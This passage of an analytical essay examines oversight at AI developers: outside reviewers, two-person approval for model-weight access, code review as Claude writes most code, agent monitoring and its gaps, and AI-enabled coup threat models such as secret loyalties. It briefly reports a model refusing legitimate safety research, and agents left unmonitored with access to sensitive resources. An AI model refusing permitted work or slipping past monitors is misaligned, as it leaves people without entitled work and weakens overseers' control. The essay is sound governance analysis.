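Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could appoint the outside reviewer itself rather than leave the choice to managers. The trust can already request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A reviewer chosen by the trust, whether METR or another, would have less reason to worry about pleasing the managers under review, though the company would still control the building and the data.

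Brundage and colleagues want to go further, with evaluators disclosing their financial ties, waiting before moving between a developer and its auditor, and working under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable verdict. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, and so stand to gain from more demand, but the rules would also bind their employers.

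None of these proposals fully replaces the rechecks used in Gujarat. A full replacement would require a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, to examine the same private evidence in a random share of cases without seeing the first evaluator's conclusions. Two honest teams could easily disagree about how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, so a single disagreement would prove little. If evaluators chosen by developers were regularly more favourable than the teams that rechecked them, that would be good evidence of a problem, but it would not show whether the cause was collusion or sincere bias.

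## Two-person approval inside AI companies

Before an outside evaluator examines a model, the developer's own staff decide who may handle it, what code goes into it and whether it is safe enough to use. Leading developers require a second person to approve some of these decisions. These requirements resemble the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but each company writes, enforces and can change its own rules.

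Anthropic has published its rules in some detail. The table draws on its February 2026 risk report and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Decision | Who must agree | Main target | What the public knows about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | The employee who asks and a second employee | Theft through one compromised account | Anthropic reports that the control exists, but not how often approvers refuse |
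| Adding code to shared codebases | The author and a human reviewer, with an automated check | Mistakes, and sabotage by one person or a model | Anthropic reports the practice; some research code stays outside it |
| Approving a risk report | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Errors in judging risk | Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and plans a roughly yearly outside check of its procedures |
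| Approving a risk report that relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks | The same two people, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Executives' interest in going ahead | The report must explain the comparison with rivals |

### Access to model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end employees' permanent access to its model weights, according to its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026). To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. By February 2026, Anthropic had a control that "requires a second employee to approve access requests for model weights".

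OpenAI described a similar rule in June 2024, under which access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which people outside the core research team could no longer access the weights alone.

Anthropic says the second approval protects against "single points of compromise", such as a thief who has taken over one employee's account. The protection weakens as more people are allowed to approve. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of taking over any given account, independently of the others. If only one particular colleague can approve the request, the thief has a 0.04% chance of controlling both accounts. If any of 20 colleagues can approve it, the thief has a 33% chance of controlling at least one of their accounts, and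 about a 0.67% chance of controlling both the requester's account and an approver's, which is 17 times as high. The thief could also use the stolen account to send an honest colleague a plausible request.

The US research organisation RAND recommended in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. There would then be fewer accounts through which a thief could reach the weights.

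The control offers less assurance against insiders. Anthropic's security standard for its strongest models does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", which the February report defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The second employee checks requests from these same people. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. The second approval may still deter an employee acting alone, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences would stop one.

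An insider can also misuse a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, and used them for things outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic confirmed the misuse after a tip from outside. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights would not have prevented this, because the contractors did not need the weights.

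*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, compares ways to make developers follow security rules. It draws on interviews with experts and on seven US compliance systems in fields such as nuclear power and health care. It rates self-regulation low for both security and likely compliance. Government-enforced standards rate high for both but would burden companies most. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but inspections and independent break-in tests would at least show whether a second approver can stop a bad request.

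### Who approves the risk assessment

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each risk report and colleagues comment on it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards.

Drafting and approval are therefore separate, but both approvers may have a stake in the release. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Like the CEO, a co-founder who owns shares gains if the company does well, and a chief science officer has also helped build the models under review.

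The officer's post combines several roles. The officer proposes policy changes with the CEO, interprets the policy, approves releases under it and receives reports of breaches. But the board must approve policy changes, staff can report a breach to another executive, and a board member receives any report about the officer. At least 200 employees also see the full risk report and could object to a bad argument, although many of them probably own shares too.

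Outside reviewers tend to weigh in late. When Anthropic arranges a full outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but by then the CEO and the officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes to move this review earlier. Risk reports also appear only every three to six months, so they often cover models already in use.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report included an internal review by Claude, the system under assessment, and that review raised at least one of thezvi's own concerns about the company's reasoning. Claude's comments may be useful, but Anthropic can't treat them as an independent check on whether Claude is safe.

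More approvers would not necessarily have caught the main known error in Anthropic's February report. According to The Next Web, the report did not consider the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, on which the company's bioweapon filters were off. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. The draft did not mention the platforms, so anyone who checked only its argument could have missed the error. A reviewer who first made their own list of places where people could use the models would have had a better chance of catching it.

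Executives also make the final decision at OpenAI. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee can review their decision. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went to the company's own governance councils. These arrangements can catch mistakes by the people who run the tests, but they offer less protection when the whole leadership has an interest in releasing the model.

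### Changes to safety rules and teams

A fixed rule can restrain approvers who want to go ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with recommendations for the whole industry and a narrower set of plans for the company. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Anthropic can still pause, but an executive who wants to release a risky model now needs to approve an argument that the benefits justify the risk, whereas under the old policy they would have had to break or change a written commitment.

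In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. The change moved some control away from managers.

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, moved the members to other work and made the team's leader "chief futurist". The company described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business. The team's job was largely to explain and promote OpenAI's mission, so its closure does not show that fewer people were checking models before release.

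According to thezvi, Elon Musk gave a different explanation for xAI's lack of a safety department, saying that everyone there is responsible for safety. Making everyone responsible can encourage engineers to raise problems, but it also makes social loafing more likely and leaves nobody whose main job is to object.

Most public information about compliance comes from the companies themselves. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have been sensible, but the same company set the rule, found the breach, judged its importance and relaxed the rule.

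### Reviewing 45 times as much code

Human review of code is the two-person check that employees do most often, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code they have to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share was over 90% in September, and the daily amount per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's securities filing.

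Suppose that in 2024 each engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. Reviewing 45 times as much code at the same pace would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who spent an entire eight-hour day on review could give about 11 minutes to an amount of code that used to get an hour, or 80 seconds if review time stayed at one hour a day.

The real fall in attention is probably smaller, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. If the two September-quarter figures count the same thing, and Claude's share was only just above 90%, people and other tools were still producing more than four times an engineer's 2024 output. People are unlikely to have started typing that much, so Claude's share may have been well above 90%, or the total may include a lot of automatically generated code that needs little reading. Some of the jump from eight to 45 may also come from comparing a typical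 engineer with an average, which a few people running many agents could raise.

Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

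The automated reviewer caught a third of the bugs that had got past the company's existing checks, which is good evidence for adding it to human review. It is much weaker evidence for replacing human reviewers, because the test included none of the bugs they had caught, and Claude might miss many of those. Claude also now reviews code that Claude wrote, so the author and the reviewer may well misunderstand a task in the same way.

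Automated tests provide a more independent check on some changes. For example, if two computers must never exchange data, Anthropic can run a test that fails whenever a change would allow them to. These tests, like Amazon's fixed rules against destructive actions, cover only dangers that somebody anticipated.

Anthropic also monitors how its employees use coding agents. In February 2026 a model examined at least a tenth of the agents' edits and commands for more than 90% of staff, and flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. In tests the monitoring model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, but Anthropic had not evaluated the filter that came after it. The people using the agents were a weak additional check, because most of them let code changes through automatically.

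Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, according to its August 2026 paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also promises controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The controls were needed because, as thezvi notes, the August risk report disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

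### Losing people who could refuse

A colleague who reviews a change can catch mistakes and can also refuse to take part in something improper. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection on a national scale. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and these people can refuse, delay or warn others. A leader would not need them if AI systems did the same work and obeyed only that leader. The paper also warns that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful ones.

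The same reasoning applies to improper orders inside an AI company, such as an instruction to hide a bad test result. Suppose each employee needed to carry out the order has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the task needs 20 people, but 19% if AI reduces that number to two. Many copies of one model would not restore this protection, because copies with the same training and instructions would mostly respond the same way.

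AI companies still employ many people who could object, but some of the conditions for the argument are starting to appear. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). One employee told Anthropic that asking a colleague for help used to create "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. The employee regretted losing the collaboration, but asking each other for help also let colleagues know what others were doing.

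Davidson and colleagues propose that developers write rules against such misuse and train models to follow them, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. They also want governments to supervise developers and to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also worry that a company could gain power undetected by using advanced AI internally. They propose limits on which employees may use such systems, a board to oversee decisions about internal use, and a separate team to enforce the rules.

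One objection is that people refuse less often than the argument assumes. Dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about the cheating. A model trained to refuse illegal orders might be more reliable than 20 frightened employees. But its refusals protect against a company's leaders only if those leaders cannot remove them. Anthropic has produced a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses less, and versions for national security customers that refuse fewer of those customers' requests. There can be good reasons for such versions, but they show that a developer can change how readily its models refuse.

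Models also refuse when they shouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes declined legitimate safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic called these refusals rare and easy to get around. That is reassuring for researchers, but if insiders can get around other refusals as easily, those refusals will not stop a determined executive.

Sharing powerful systems with more groups also gives thieves more targets. Giving those groups monitored access instead of the weights would reduce that risk, but the developer could then cut them off.

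Anthropic's policy recommends that companies whose AI dramatically speeds up research adopt controls that even the most privileged insiders cannot get around, "up to and including the company's CEO". Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in early November 2026 that it was close to that point. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies do not.

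The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. It intends to publish noteworthy findings in its risk reports, which the CEO approves. The system could act as a check on the CEO only if it sent any alert about the CEO directly to the board or the Trust, and if someone outside the CEO's control could confirm that nobody had switched it off.
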